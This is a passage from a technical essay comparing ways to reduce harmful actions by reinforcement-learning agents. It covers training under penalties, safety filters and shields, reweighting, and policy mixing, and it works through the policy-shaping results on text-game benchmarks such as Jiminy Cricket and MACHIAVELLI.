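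With the true labels, the average loss was about 4 per cent. That figure depends heavily on *Zork III*, where the restricted agent happened to do better, with 15.47 per cent against 12.19. Without that game the loss is about 9 per cent, which is still small given that nearly all the immorality was removed.

Policy shaping also works better than two simpler alternatives. The first is to stop the ordinary agent early, which reduces its immorality because it has less time to do harm, but the researchers found that policy shaping reduced immorality by more at every length of play. The second is to choose at random whether the ordinary agent plays each game or stays idle. If an idle agent scores zero on both measures, the ordinary agent would have to play in 61 per cent of games to bring average immorality down to 1.90, and average completion would be 2.23 per cent, compared with 3.64 per cent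 with policy shaping.

The main weakness of the claim is that all these agents were bad at the games. They seldom reached the immoral acts that earn points, so banning those acts barely lowered their scores. The experiment is good evidence that training can remove needless harm with almost no loss of points, but weak evidence about harm that earns points. The later MACHIAVELLI results are more informative because those agents get further. The conscience agent earned 27.65 per cent of points, compared with 29.67 per cent for the reward-only agent, and its violation score was 106 rather than 162.

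### Why learning under a penalty can preserve reward

An agent that trains under a penalty can learn other routes during training. For example, an agent trained only for reward might value a harmless route through a side door at 0.5 because it got lost on an early try, although the route is really worth 2.9. If a control forbids this agent to kill or deceive after training, it will walk round, which is worth 1, instead of using the door. An agent trained under the same ban would have tried both harmless options many times and would probably have learned what the door is worth. The ban would reduce the first agent's reward by 2 points and the second agent's by 0.1.

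Robotics provides some evidence for this. Engineers often put a safety filter between a learned policy and a robot to check each proposed movement and replace any unsafe one with the closest safe one. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) flew a small drone along a set path with such a filter switched on. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately than one trained without it, which followed the path poorly. Adding a filter only after training can also cause "chattering", in which the policy keeps proposing a forbidden movement, the filter keeps blocking it, and the robot jerks back and forth.

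The method runs the filter during training and subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows with the square of the filter's correction, so the agent loses much more reward for proposing a very unsafe movement than a slightly unsafe one. Each practice flight also starts from a state that the filter can keep safe.

Other work supports this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a car learning to drift needed heavy corrections from its safety filter at first and few later, and it earned more reward on average than a car trained without the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains robots for a touchdown game with the same filter they will have when they play, so that they learn tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that learning inside a filter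 need not lower the best performance an agent can eventually reach within the safety limits. The theorem applies to unlimited training, so it does not guarantee that an agent will reach that performance in 15,000 steps.

These filters guard against crashes, which engineers can often predict from physics, and nobody has a comparable model of deception. The advantage of practising under the rules that will apply later does carry over. However, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that an agent may come to depend on the filter and do badly if somebody removes it.

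Training under a restriction can also reduce the harm an agent does while it learns. In the Jiminy Cricket games, the agent with a conscience acted immorally less often than the ordinary agent at every stage of training. Harm during training hardly matters in a text game, but it would matter a great deal with a robot that learns by trial and error among people.

### Retraining and rare penalties

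Changing a balance set during training requires retraining the agent. On one Jiminy Cricket game, a training run of 15,000 steps took about four hours. If the other games took as long, trying one new value of λ in all 125 runs would take about 500 hours of computing, not including time for the classifier. Retraining is also needed when people change their minds about which harms matter, since a penalty on killing does not protect against spying.

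A reward penalty can also fail because the agent rarely receives it. If an agent trains for 50,000 steps and meets a guard once every 1,000 steps, it would have 50 encounters and, at its original rate of killing, receive at most about 33 penalties. For a harm that is possible only once every 20,000 steps, it might receive one or two penalties among thousands of rewards for other things. On the larger simulated networks, reward shaping failed almost completely, and Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have become too rare or too diluted for the agents to learn from.

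The artificial conscience is less exposed to this problem because its classifier has learned about harm from other data. It can lower the value of killing a guard the first time the agent meets one, whereas a reward penalty can teach the agent only after it has killed somebody.

### Policies that take the balance as an input

Developers can train one policy for many balances at once instead of retraining for each one. The agent receives the desired weights w along with its situation, so the policy becomes π(a | s, w). *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) describes the aim as a single policy that people can steer by changing w when they use it.

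*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train such a policy. Before each game, the program draws random weights that add up to 1, for example 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety. The agent plays with those weights as an input, and a second network estimates each kind of reward separately. The program then multiplies each estimate by its weight, adds the results, and uses the total to update the policy. After many games with different weights, the agent should be able to handle weights it was not trained on.

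To test whether the weights control behaviour, the researchers gave their agents 30 different sets of weights and measured the rank correlation between each objective's weight and the reward the agent earned for it. A value of 1 means that a higher weight always brought more of that reward, 0 means no relation, and −1 means that it always brought less. In Tetris, the values for the three objectives ranged from 0.70 to 0.87, and an agent whose weights changed halfway through a game began to rotate pieces much more often. In a battle game, the value for the "tower" objective was only 0.06. In Snake, one objective reached 0.96 but another was −0.66, so raising that weight tended to reduce the reward it was meant to increase.

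These results come from the best runs out of 30 for each game, so a typical agent may well be harder to control. Agents trained in the ordinary way also tended to get better results, so making a policy adjustable reduces performance in at least some environments. People need to test each weight before they rely on it. A weight labelled "avoid harm" that did nothing, or did the opposite, would be worse than no control, because people would trust it.

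Part of the difficulty is that weighted sums can jump from one extreme to the other at a single value of λ. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) instead scores policies by a smoothed version of their largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. Take the earlier policies A, B and C, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 and harms of 10, 6 and 0. The ideal is a reward of 10 with no harm. At equal weights, the largest shortfalls are 10, 6 and 10. B's is the smallest, so this score selects B, which no weighted sum could do. For problems small enough to list every situation in a table, the paper proves that each setting of the weights gives exactly one best outcome, and that a small change in the weights changes that outcome only a little. A control should behave this way, but the proof does not cover the large neural networks that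 play text games.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts the preferences in a language model's prompt. It reports that a single model reached a range of trade-offs comparable to that of models trained separately for each preference, which suggests that the loss of performance in the games is not inevitable.

The input can also be a limit on harm. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car that needs different limits on an empty highway and in a crowded city. They aim for a single policy π(a | s, ε) that earns as much reward as possible within whatever limit ε it receives.

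Their method first trains agents at a few fixed limits, and uses the data to learn how the values of reward and harm change with the limit. For any new limit, it then calculates the price λ that keeps expected harm within it, and raises the probability of actions for which

Q_reward(s, a) − λ Q_harm(s, a)

is high. Finally, it trains a single policy to imitate these choices across many limits. Yao and colleagues report better safety and performance than the methods they compared it with. They also prove that the errors in the estimated values at untried limits shrink as the number of training limits grows, if those values depend on the limit in a fairly simple way.

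More recent methods learn from a fixed set of recordings, so an unsafe agent does not have to practise. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains one policy for many limits and reports better trade-offs between reward and harm than earlier methods on a standard benchmark. *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its planner also adapts to changing limits without retraining.

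These methods are worth considering for a developer who has not yet trained an agent and already knows which harms matter. They keep the main advantage of training under a restriction, and people can still change the balance afterwards. They help much less with an agent already trained only for points, because its network has no input for the balance, and a new input would have no useful effect until further training connected it to behaviour. That training would need a measure of harm as well as the game's points, and the original training never used such a measure. Even an adjustable policy covers only the objectives it was trained on, so an operator who can set one weight for "violations" cannot use it to reduce spying while leaving trespassing alone.

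When deployed, *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks the action with the highest expected reward among those it predicts will stay within the harm limit. A similar check could be added to a finished text-game agent from outside. The agent already estimates reward and lacks only an estimate of harm, which somebody else can train without changing the agent.

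## Changing the choices of a finished agent

After training, a text-game agent still computes a probability for each available action, and a program can change those probabilities before the agent acts. The program needs an estimate of how harmful each action is and a rule for combining that estimate with the agent's probabilities. At the gate, the agent kills the guard with probability 0.67, deceives him with probability 0.24 and walks round with probability 0.09. The program can average these numbers with a second set of probabilities, multiply each by a penalty, or set some of them to zero. All three rules make killing less likely, but they affect the agent's other actions differently.

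### Mixing the agent with a classifier

Mujtaba and colleagues use an average:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a).

P_RL is the trained policy, and P_attribute is a second policy built only from a harm classifier's scores. An action's score is positive if the action probably involves killing and negative if it probably does not. A score of 2 means a probability of about 88 per cent, and −2 means about 12 per cent. The program reverses the signs before applying softmax so that P_attribute gives safer actions higher probabilities, because otherwise the formula would steer the agent towards killing.

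Suppose the classifier scores the three actions at +2, −2 and −2. With the signs reversed, softmax gives 0.01, 0.50 and 0.50.

| α | Kill | Deceive | Walk round | Average action value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 2.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 2.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.73 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.51 |

Every column changes linearly with α, because α is the probability that the classifier makes the decision instead of the trained agent. For a single choice, mixing is therefore identical to the coin-flip baseline between the trained agent and an agent that follows only the classifier. The two differ over a whole game, because mixing repeats the coin flip at every step.

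One advantage of mixing is that α means the same thing whatever the scale of the game's points. If the action values were 30, 20 and 10, the agent would kill the guard almost every time without mixing, and mixing at α = 0.5 would still reduce that to about half the time.

The straight line is a drawback when someone wants to prevent an act almost completely. Reducing killing to one encounter in a hundred would require an α of about 0.999. The classifier would then determine almost every choice in the game, including those about doors and levers, for which its output isn't useful.

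The formula also works poorly when a person wants to avoid several harms at once. Mujtaba and colleagues compute one set of probabilities for each kind of harm and average them with equal weights. Suppose a second classifier scores the three actions for deception at −2, +2 and −2. The killing classifier's scores give deceiving and walking round a probability of about 0.5 each, and the deception classifier's scores do the same for killing and walking round. The averages are about 0.25 for killing, 0.25 for deceiving and 0.50 for walking round. Even at α = 1, the agent would break a rule about half the time, although both classifiers score walking round as safe. The main text-game experiments avoid this problem because each agent steers away from only one kind of violation.

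### Reweighting by estimated harm

Reweighting multiplies each probability by a factor that shrinks as the harm grows:

π_λ(a) = P_RL(a) exp(−λ c(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ_b P_RL(b) exp(−λ c(b)).

Here c(a) is the estimated harm of action a, λ is zero or more, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the harm is 1 for killing and 0 for the other two actions, and λ is 2. The probability of killing is then multiplied by about 0.135, and dividing by Z (about 0.42) gives the three probabilities as 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21.

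The artificial conscience gave the same three numbers with a penalty of 2 on killing. For a softmax agent, multiplying an action's probability by exp(−λ) is the same as subtracting λ from its action value. People can therefore apply the conscience's rule to an agent trained without it, although that agent has not learned to plan around the penalty.

The formula may look arbitrary, but it is the answer to a definite question: which policy lowers expected harm while staying as close as possible to the original? The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence,

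KL(π ‖ P_RL) = Σ_a π(a) log(π(a) / P_RL(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and it grows when the new policy favours actions that the old one rarely took. The aim is to minimise

F(π) = KL(π ‖ P_RL) + λ Σ_a π(a) c(a).

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, show that the reweighted policy is the only solution. The proof is short:

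1. Write λc(a) as −log exp(−λc(a)) and put everything under one sum. This gives F(π) = Σ_a π(a) log[π(a) / (P_RL(a) exp(−λc(a)))].
2. By the definition of π_λ, the denominator inside the logarithm equals Z · π_λ(a).
3. Hence F(π) = KL(π ‖ π_λ) − log Z.
4. Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only for identical policies. So F is lowest when π = π_λ.

At the gate with λ = 2, F is 1.33 for the original policy, 1.09 for a complete ban on killing, 0.94 for the mixture at α = 0.5 and 0.86 for the reweighted policy.

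Staying close to the old policy is only useful if that policy's probabilities reflect reward. A softmax agent's probabilities do, because the logarithm of each one is the action value minus a constant. Minimising F therefore maximises expected action value minus λ times expected harm, plus a bonus for spreading the choice over several actions. Apart from the bonus, this is the weighted sum of reward and harm, applied to one decision at a time.

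Kwon and colleagues also prove that raising λ never raises the expected predicted harm of the next action. This harm falls at a rate equal to the variance of c under the current policy. The variance at the gate is about 0.22 when λ is 0, so raising λ to 0.1 lowers the probability of killing by about 0.02. If all available actions are equally harmful, the variance is zero and changing λ has no effect.

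Neither rule is better in every respect, even in this small example. Reweighting at λ = 1.36 and mixing at α = 0.5 make the agent kill the guard equally often. Reweighting keeps more reward, averaging 2.16 compared with 2.04, because it preserves the agent's preference for deceiving over walking round. For the same reason, the agent deceives 48 per cent of the time under reweighting, compared with 37 per cent under mixing. Someone who counts all violations equally might prefer mixing, although its advantage here comes from a classifier that ignores deception and happens to treat deceiving and walking round alike.

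Reweighting is also more sensitive to the size of the points, because λ has to match their scale just as the conscience's penalty does.

### Where policy shaping came from

The name comes from *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013), which Mujtaba and colleagues cite for their method of mixing. But Griffith and colleagues multiplied the two policies:

π(a) ∝ P_agent(a) × P_feedback(a).

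This is reweighting with λ = 1 and c(a) = −log P_feedback(a). At the gate, using the killing classifier's probabilities instead of the feedback would give action probabilities of about 0.04, 0.71 and 0.26, whereas mixing at α = 0.5 leaves killing at 0.34.

Griffith and colleagues applied their method while the agent was still learning. A simulated teacher labelled its actions "right" or "wrong" in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. Suppose each label is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. Before considering the labels on other actions, the probability that this action is optimal is

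C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If C is 0.8, two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones give a probability of 0.94. With no labels, every action gets the same factor, so multiplying leaves the agent's policy unchanged.

Mixing more closely resembles an earlier method, "control sharing", which was developed by Knox and Stone and used as a comparison by Griffith and colleagues. With some probability, the agent takes the action with the best feedback, and otherwise it chooses for itself. Reward was scored on a scale where zero is the result without feedback. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, multiplication scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while control sharing scored 0.34 and 0.07. When only 55 per cent of the labels were correct, control sharing scored −2.87 in Pac-Man and multiplication −0.01.

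These results favour multiplication, but it may not be the better rule for a finished agent. The agents were still learning, so bad advice could also spoil what they learned. The multiplying method was also given the true value of C, which let it give less weight to unreliable labels.

### Forbidding flagged actions

A filter removes harmful actions completely. If A is the set of allowed actions, then

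π(a) = P_RL(a) / Σ_{b in A} P_RL(b) for actions in A, and π(a) = 0 for all others.

When a filter forbids killing the guard, the agent deceives him with probability 0.73 and walks round him with probability 0.27. As λ grows, reweighting approaches the same probabilities. At λ = 5.3, the agent kills the guard in only one encounter in a hundred, and the ratio of deceiving to walking round has not changed.

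Researchers often call such a filter a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves systems correct. The paper describes a preemptive shield, which removes unsafe actions from the available actions before the agent chooses, and a post-posed shield, which lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield suits a finished agent particularly well because it needs no access to the agent's probabilities and the agent needs no information about the shield.

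The action that replaces a forbidden one can greatly affect how often the agent lies. In the simplest post-posed shield, the replacement is an arbitrary but fixed safe action. If the shield replaces killing with walking round, the agent deceives the guard 24 per cent of the time and walks round 76 per cent of the time. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest a less restrictive version, in which the agent ranks its actions and the shield takes the highest one that is safe. The agent then deceives the guard 91 per cent of the time, even though both shields forbid the same act. An operator who cares about lying should therefore forbid it explicitly rather than rely on the choice of replacement.

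Filtering can be partial. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) designed a shield for finished policies with an enforcement parameter that people can change while the agent is running. The shield enforces bans, and it can also ensure that a desired event eventually happens, such as a robot returning to its charging station, by shifting the policy's probabilities towards actions that make progress. At a low setting the robot mostly follows its trained policy, and at a high setting it visits the required places more often. Anand and colleagues prove that a low enough setting can make the loss of reward as small as one likes, provided that the robot can get from any permitted state to any other. Their method needs a map of which states lead to which, which is realistic for a robot on a factory floor but less so for a story with thousands of scenes.

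A filter also needs a rule for situations where it forbids every action, such as text-game scenes with no harmless option. If every option is equally harmful, reweighting returns the agent's original choice. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, the filter for the touchdown robots first searches for a safe action close to the one the robot proposed, and switches to a separately learned fallback policy if the search fails. For a text game, the simplest fallback is to allow the least harmful action, which requires the classifier to rank harms as well as detect them.

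### How random choices add up

The difference between mixing and the other two rules is clearest when nothing ethical is at stake. In the earlier example of the vault with three harmless levers, a filter removes nothing, and reweighting multiplies every probability by the same factor, which cancels when the program divides by Z. If the agent knows which lever opens the vault, it pulls that lever as reliably as before under both rules.

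Mixing still interferes. If the classifier gives all three levers the same score, P_attribute is one third for each. At α = 0.2, a perfect player pulls the right lever with probability 0.8 + 0.2/3, or about 0.867. This seems a small loss, but if the player needs ten right choices in a row, the chance of success is 0.867¹⁰, or about 24 per cent. With m options at each step and n necessary choices, the chance is

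[1 − α(1 − 1/m)]ⁿ.

The coin-flip baseline does much better here. For each game, it uses the perfect player throughout with probability 1 − α, and otherwise a player that acts randomly.

| α | Success with mixing at every step | Success with one coin toss per game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 71% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 24% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |

This example is unfavorable to mixing because it assumes that one wrong choice ruins the game. In many games, a player can go back and try another lever, losing mostly time. The example also leaves out the benefit of mixing, that the agent does less harm in scenes where harm is possible. Still, mixing works worst in long tasks that depend on precise sequences of actions, and these are the tasks people are most likely to use reinforcement learning for.

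The classifier can favour one harmless lever over another, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose the three levers score −5, −6 and −8 for killing. The classifier's estimates of the probability of killing are then about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.03 per cent, so all three are harmless for practical purposes. With the signs reversed, softmax gives 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The mixture therefore pushes the agent strongly towards the third lever because of a difference in risk that hardly anyone would care about. Reweighting with the estimated probabilities of killing at λ = 2 changes the levers' relative probabilities by less than 2 per cent.

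A simple repair would be to mix only in scenes where the classifier flags at least one action. The agent would then act alone at the vault and share control at the gate. This would make mixing more like a filter and add a threshold that somebody has to set.

### Harm that comes later

All three rules can fail when they rely on a judgement of one action at a time. Suppose a smuggler offers the agent a job, and accepting has an action value of 3 and declining 2. Accepting breaks no moral rule, but two scenes later the agent must either kill a witness or betray a friend. A classifier that judges only the present action gives both answers a harm of 0, so reweighting leaves the probability of accepting at 0.73, however large λ is. The classifier detects harm only in the later scene, when both options are harmful.

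Engineers meet the same problem with physical systems. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car that has to brake long before it reaches the edge of a cliff. They also work through a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Up to 2 litres a second can flow in, possibly with nothing flowing out, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. At 94 litres, opening the valve looks safe for the next second, but the tank may be full by the time the valve can close. Their shield therefore prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres.

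To find that limit, Alshiekh and colleagues treat safety as a game against the environment. They write down the safety rules and a simplified model of everything the environment might do. An algorithm then finds every state from which the agent can stay safe even if the environment always does the worst thing the model allows. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent within those states. This guarantees safety only if the model covers everything that can really happen. Nobody has such a model for deception or betrayal, and it is often hard even to say which states would count as unsafe.

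A control added after training also cannot give the agent skills it never learned. If the agent undervalues the side door past the guard, reweighting and filtering will not correct the mistake. Mixing may send the agent through the door by chance, but it will then reach scenes where it estimates action values poorly. Even if it succeeds, it will not learn from the success because its training is over.

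An agent can also get stuck, as when a robot's policy keeps proposing a movement that its filter blocks. A text-game agent might keep returning to the gate because its policy still ranks killing the guard highest. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a related criticism of most post-posed shields, which act only when the agent is about to take an unsafe action. By then the safe alternatives may be poor, even if a small change of course a few steps earlier would have sacrificed almost no reward.

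One way to change a finished agent's choices is to train a second policy that takes over when the agent gets into trouble, which can be done without altering the original agent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such recovery policies as especially useful where it is easier to recognise danger than to work out the best behaviour.

### Estimating future harm

The usual remedy for delayed harm is to learn an action value for harm in the same way that the agent learns one for reward. Write

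Q_H(s, a) = expected value of c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …,

where c₁ is the harm of taking action a now, c₂ is the harm of the next action, and so on. All three rules can then use Q_H in place of the one-step judgement. If γ is 1, accepting the smuggler's job has a future harm of 1 and declining has a future harm of 0. Reweighting at λ = 2 lowers the probability of accepting from 0.73 to 0.27, so the agent usually avoids the situation in which it would have to kill or betray someone.

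A program can learn Q_H from recorded games. After each step, it moves its estimate for that step towards the harm that just occurred plus γ times its estimate for the following step. The estimated harm rises first for the scene with the witness, then for the scene before it, and eventually for accepting the job. The agent's own action values stay unchanged, so this is still a post-hoc control.

But estimating future harm requires more than a one-step classifier does: a record of play in the environment where people will use the agent, with harm judged at every step. The text-game classifiers work in new games because a sentence about stabbing somebody means much the same in any story, but whether a smuggler's job ends in murder depends on the plot of the particular game. A control that looked ahead would therefore probably lose much of the convenience of training the classifiers once and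 applying them everywhere.

The record must also include the harmless alternatives. If the trained agent accepts the job in nearly every game, there may be too little data on what happens when it declines. The agent would then have to explore, which could cause harm outside a simulation.

It also matters whose future behaviour the estimate describes. Suppose the agent picks up the sword it passes on its way to the gate. Without a control, it will probably use the sword to kill the guard, so picking it up has a high expected harm, but under a strict ban on killing the same action may be harmless. *RECREG* (2026) describes how an earlier method, Recovery RL, handles this by estimating the safety of the combined policy (the agent plus the interventions). That is the right quantity to estimate when the control is fixed, but when it is adjustable, the combined policy changes whenever someone changes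 α or λ, so an estimate learned at one setting can be wrong at another.

Finally, mistakes in the estimate directly cause mistakes in the control. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) use a learned estimate of future harm to shield an agent's action probabilities, and prove an upper bound on the agent's expected harm. The bound depends on the estimate's accuracy, so it gives little assurance when that accuracy is unknown.

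### Results with fixed policies

Two recent studies from the University of Virginia test reweighting on fixed policies. The agents must reach hidden goals or run as fast as possible, and they incur a cost when they hit an obstacle or break a speed limit. Each agent remembers its earlier attempts at a task, so it can adapt to unfamiliar tasks without further training.

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, reweight by future harm, but only when an action would exceed a budget. For discrete actions, their rule is

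π(a) ∝ P(a) exp(−max(0, Q_H(a) − B)),

where B is the part of the budget that the agent has not yet spent. If B is 5, an action with a predicted future cost of 3 keeps its full weight, and an action with a predicted cost of 7 has its weight multiplied by exp(−2), or 0.135. The agent becomes more cautious as it uses up its budget. To avoid underestimating harm, the researchers train several cost estimators and use the highest prediction.

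The table gives averages over 100 test tasks in each of three environments. The reward scales differ, so the rows should be read separately.

| Environment | Reward before | Reward after | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with hidden goal and obstacles | 0.62 | 0.90 | 1.66 | 0.87 |
| Four-legged runner (Ant) | 247.8 | 324.4 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 252.8 | 154.3 | 1.84 | 0.35 |

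In two of these environments, the control improved both measures, so the original policy was well below the Pareto frontier. In two other navigation tasks, the control at first raised both the reward and the cost. From the second or third attempt on, it lowered the average cost by 20 per cent in one task and 25 per cent in the other.

In HalfCheetah, the control reduced cost by 81 per cent and reward by 39 per cent. This is still better than choosing at random, in each episode, whether to run the original policy or leave the robot idle. If an idle robot earns nothing and breaks no limits, running the original policy in 61 per cent of episodes would give the same average reward, but the average cost would be 1.12 instead of 0.35. The researchers suggest that the control was overcautious in this environment because its prediction errors were largest there.

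They also compared reweighting with a hard filter that excludes any action predicted to exceed the budget. The results were similar in most environments. They preferred reweighting because a small prediction error near the filter's threshold can exclude a good action.

The results are encouraging for control after training, but the original policies had already trained with a penalty on cost and received the budget as an input. A policy trained only for reward may have learned fewer safe alternatives, which would leave fewer to choose from when adjusting it later. The researchers also trained the cost estimators alongside the policy, and part of that training changed a network that the estimators share with the policy. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training rather than the reweighting.

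In their study of algorithm distillation, Kwon and colleagues reweight by the predicted cost of only the next step, in environments drawn from the same benchmarks. Their program adjusts λ automatically, starting at 0, raising it after an episode that goes over budget and lowering it after one that stays under. This reduced the average cost in all five environments but also reduced the final reward in four of them, whereas the control based on future cost increased reward in four out of five. Looking ahead may help an agent avoid trouble without giving up much reward, which would explain this pattern, but the two studies started from different policies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

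*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It shields "options", which are courses of action that last several steps. On a map with random events, judging whole options was significantly safer than judging single actions. The agents were still learning while the shield was active, so they could adapt to it, unlike a finished agent.

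## Policy shaping tested on text games

Mujtaba and colleagues tested mixing on text-game agents. Unlike the agents in the University of Virginia studies, these agents trained only for points, with no penalty for harm. The team first posted the study in November 2025, and AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, later accepted it.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained one agent for each of ten games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, including *Battlemage*, *Undercover Agent* and *A Midsummer Night's Choice*. Without changing the agents, they then mixed each agent's action probabilities with those of a harm classifier, giving the classifier a weight of α in every decision. Each main test targeted one kind of violation, so an agent steered away from deception used only the deception classifier, and nothing discouraged it from killing. Each agent played its game ten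 times at each setting.

The total violations for a given α are therefore averaged over ten differently steered players in ten games, or about 1,000 playthroughs. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with the artificial conscience, which applies its penalty during training. Its classifiers flagged immorality in general, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking, so it discouraged many kinds of harm at once.

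| Player | Points (%) | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward, unshaped | 29.67 | 162 |
| α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| α = 0.4 | 16.7 | 102 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| α = 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 |
| α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 |
| α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Random | 11.98 | 100 |
| Trained with a conscience | 27.65 | 106 |

### The effect on the chosen violation

The researchers' main claim is that policy shaping at α = 0.5 lowers agents' scores on the benchmark by 62 points for violations and 67 points for power, without retraining. They tested it on 600 combinations of setting, violation and game, using one classifier for each kind of violation and ten agents.

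The effect is stronger on the violation that the classifier targets. In the next table, each score for a shaped agent comes from an agent steered away from the violation in that row, so no single agent achieved all the scores in a column. The conscience-trained scores all come from the same set of agents.

| Violation | Unshaped | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
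| Deception | 142 | 92 | 79 | 65 | 98 |
| Killing | 162 | 104 | 101 | 50 | 102 |
| Physical harm | 180 | 104 | 85 | 62 | 113 |
| Non-physical harm | 185 | 110 | 89 | 59 | 124 |
| Intending harm | 172 | 98 | 75 | 47 | 114 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 99 | 84 | 76 | 105 |
| Unfairness | 172 | 116 | 100 | 90 | 121 |
| Stealing | 134 | 103 | 93 | 71 | 105 |
| Spying | 130 | 88 | 91 | 78 | 111 |
| Trespassing | 197 | 102 | 93 | 83 | 102 |

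At α = 0.5, the targeted score is lower than the conscience-trained agent's for all ten violations, and at α = 0.2 for nine. So someone can choose one kind of harm, such as deception, after an agent is trained and reduce it to well below the conscience-trained agent's level.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the conscience, which had to reduce every kind of harm at once. A conscience trained to prevent only deception might have scored much lower than 98 on deception. The researchers also trained it at only one strength, and a heavier penalty might have reduced violations further. Total violations are a fairer comparison, and they differ only slightly, at 100 for shaping with α = 0.5 and 106 for the conscience.

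The total falls less than the targeted scores because avoiding one violation often means committing another. In one scene the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or leave him alive but take his water and supplies. A player steered only away from killing will tend to rob him. Mujtaba and colleagues note that the games often offer a milder violation, such as deception, as the alternative to killing. At α = 1, the ten targeted scores average 68, while the total is still 95.

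Policy shaping can also target several types of violation at once. The researchers tested pairs drawn from deception, physical harm and non-physical harm, giving each type equal weight. At α = 0.5, players steered away from two types averaged 97 total violations and 14.1 per cent of points, compared with 100 and 15.6 per cent for players steered away from one. Adding a second target reduced violations slightly and lowered the score further.

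### The loss of points

At α = 0.5, the agent loses 47 per cent of its points. This understates the damage to what it learned, because a player choosing at random earns 12 per cent of the available points. Training gave the unshaped agent a lead of 17.7 percentage points over the random player. The agent keeps 41 per cent of that lead at α = 0.2 and 20 per cent at α = 0.5.

At α = 1 the lead is gone, because the classifier plays alone, without any influence from the trained agent. Players at this setting commit fewer violations than the conscience-trained agent, as Mujtaba and colleagues point out, but the conscience-trained agent earns more than twice as many points.

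Given only an instruction to play as a good and moral person, the small language model LLaMA 2 7B earned 12.4 per cent of points with 97 violations, almost the same as policy shaping at α = 0.8, one of the highest settings.

Most of the change comes from raising α from 0 to 0.2, which accounts for 59 per cent of the points that the agent loses between 0 and 1 and 83 per cent of the violations that it avoids. When α rises from 0.5 to 1, the agent avoids only five more violations and loses almost four percentage points. There is therefore little reason to set α above 0.5 unless the aim is to prevent killing in particular, since the score for killing halves between 0.5 and 1.

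Mujtaba and colleagues' results suggest that most of the loss of points is avoidable, although they describe it as a necessary trade-off between reward and ethical behaviour. The conscience-trained agent and the shaped agent at α = 0.2 both commit 106 violations in total, but the first earns 27.65 per cent of points and the second 19.2. Reducing violations to that level therefore requires losing at most about 2 percentage points, while the shaped agent loses 10.5. It must lose the other 8.5 because it never learned some harmless routes or because shaping disturbed choices that had no ethical stakes.

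Disturbance probably accounts for a large part of the lost points. The researchers also applied shaping at α = 0.2 to the conscience-trained agents, which already did much less harm. These agents lost 34 per cent of their points, compared with 35 per cent for the reward-only agents. Their total violations fell only from 106 to 104, and their deception score stayed at 98 when the classifier targeted deception. If the loss depended mainly on how much harm shaping prevented, the conscience-trained agents should have lost far less. In their later study of network defence, Mujtaba and colleagues describe the text-game method's reliance on a fixed strategy throughout a game as a limitation.

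### Comparison with a coin flip

The published averages are enough to compare shaping with the coin-flip baseline. Suppose the coin picks the reward-only agent with probability 0.41 and the random player otherwise. Average points are 0.41 × 29.67 + 0.59 × 11.98, or about 19.2 per cent, the same as for shaping at α = 0.2. Average violations are 0.41 × 162 + 0.59 × 100, or about 125. Shaping averages 106 violations, well below the baseline.

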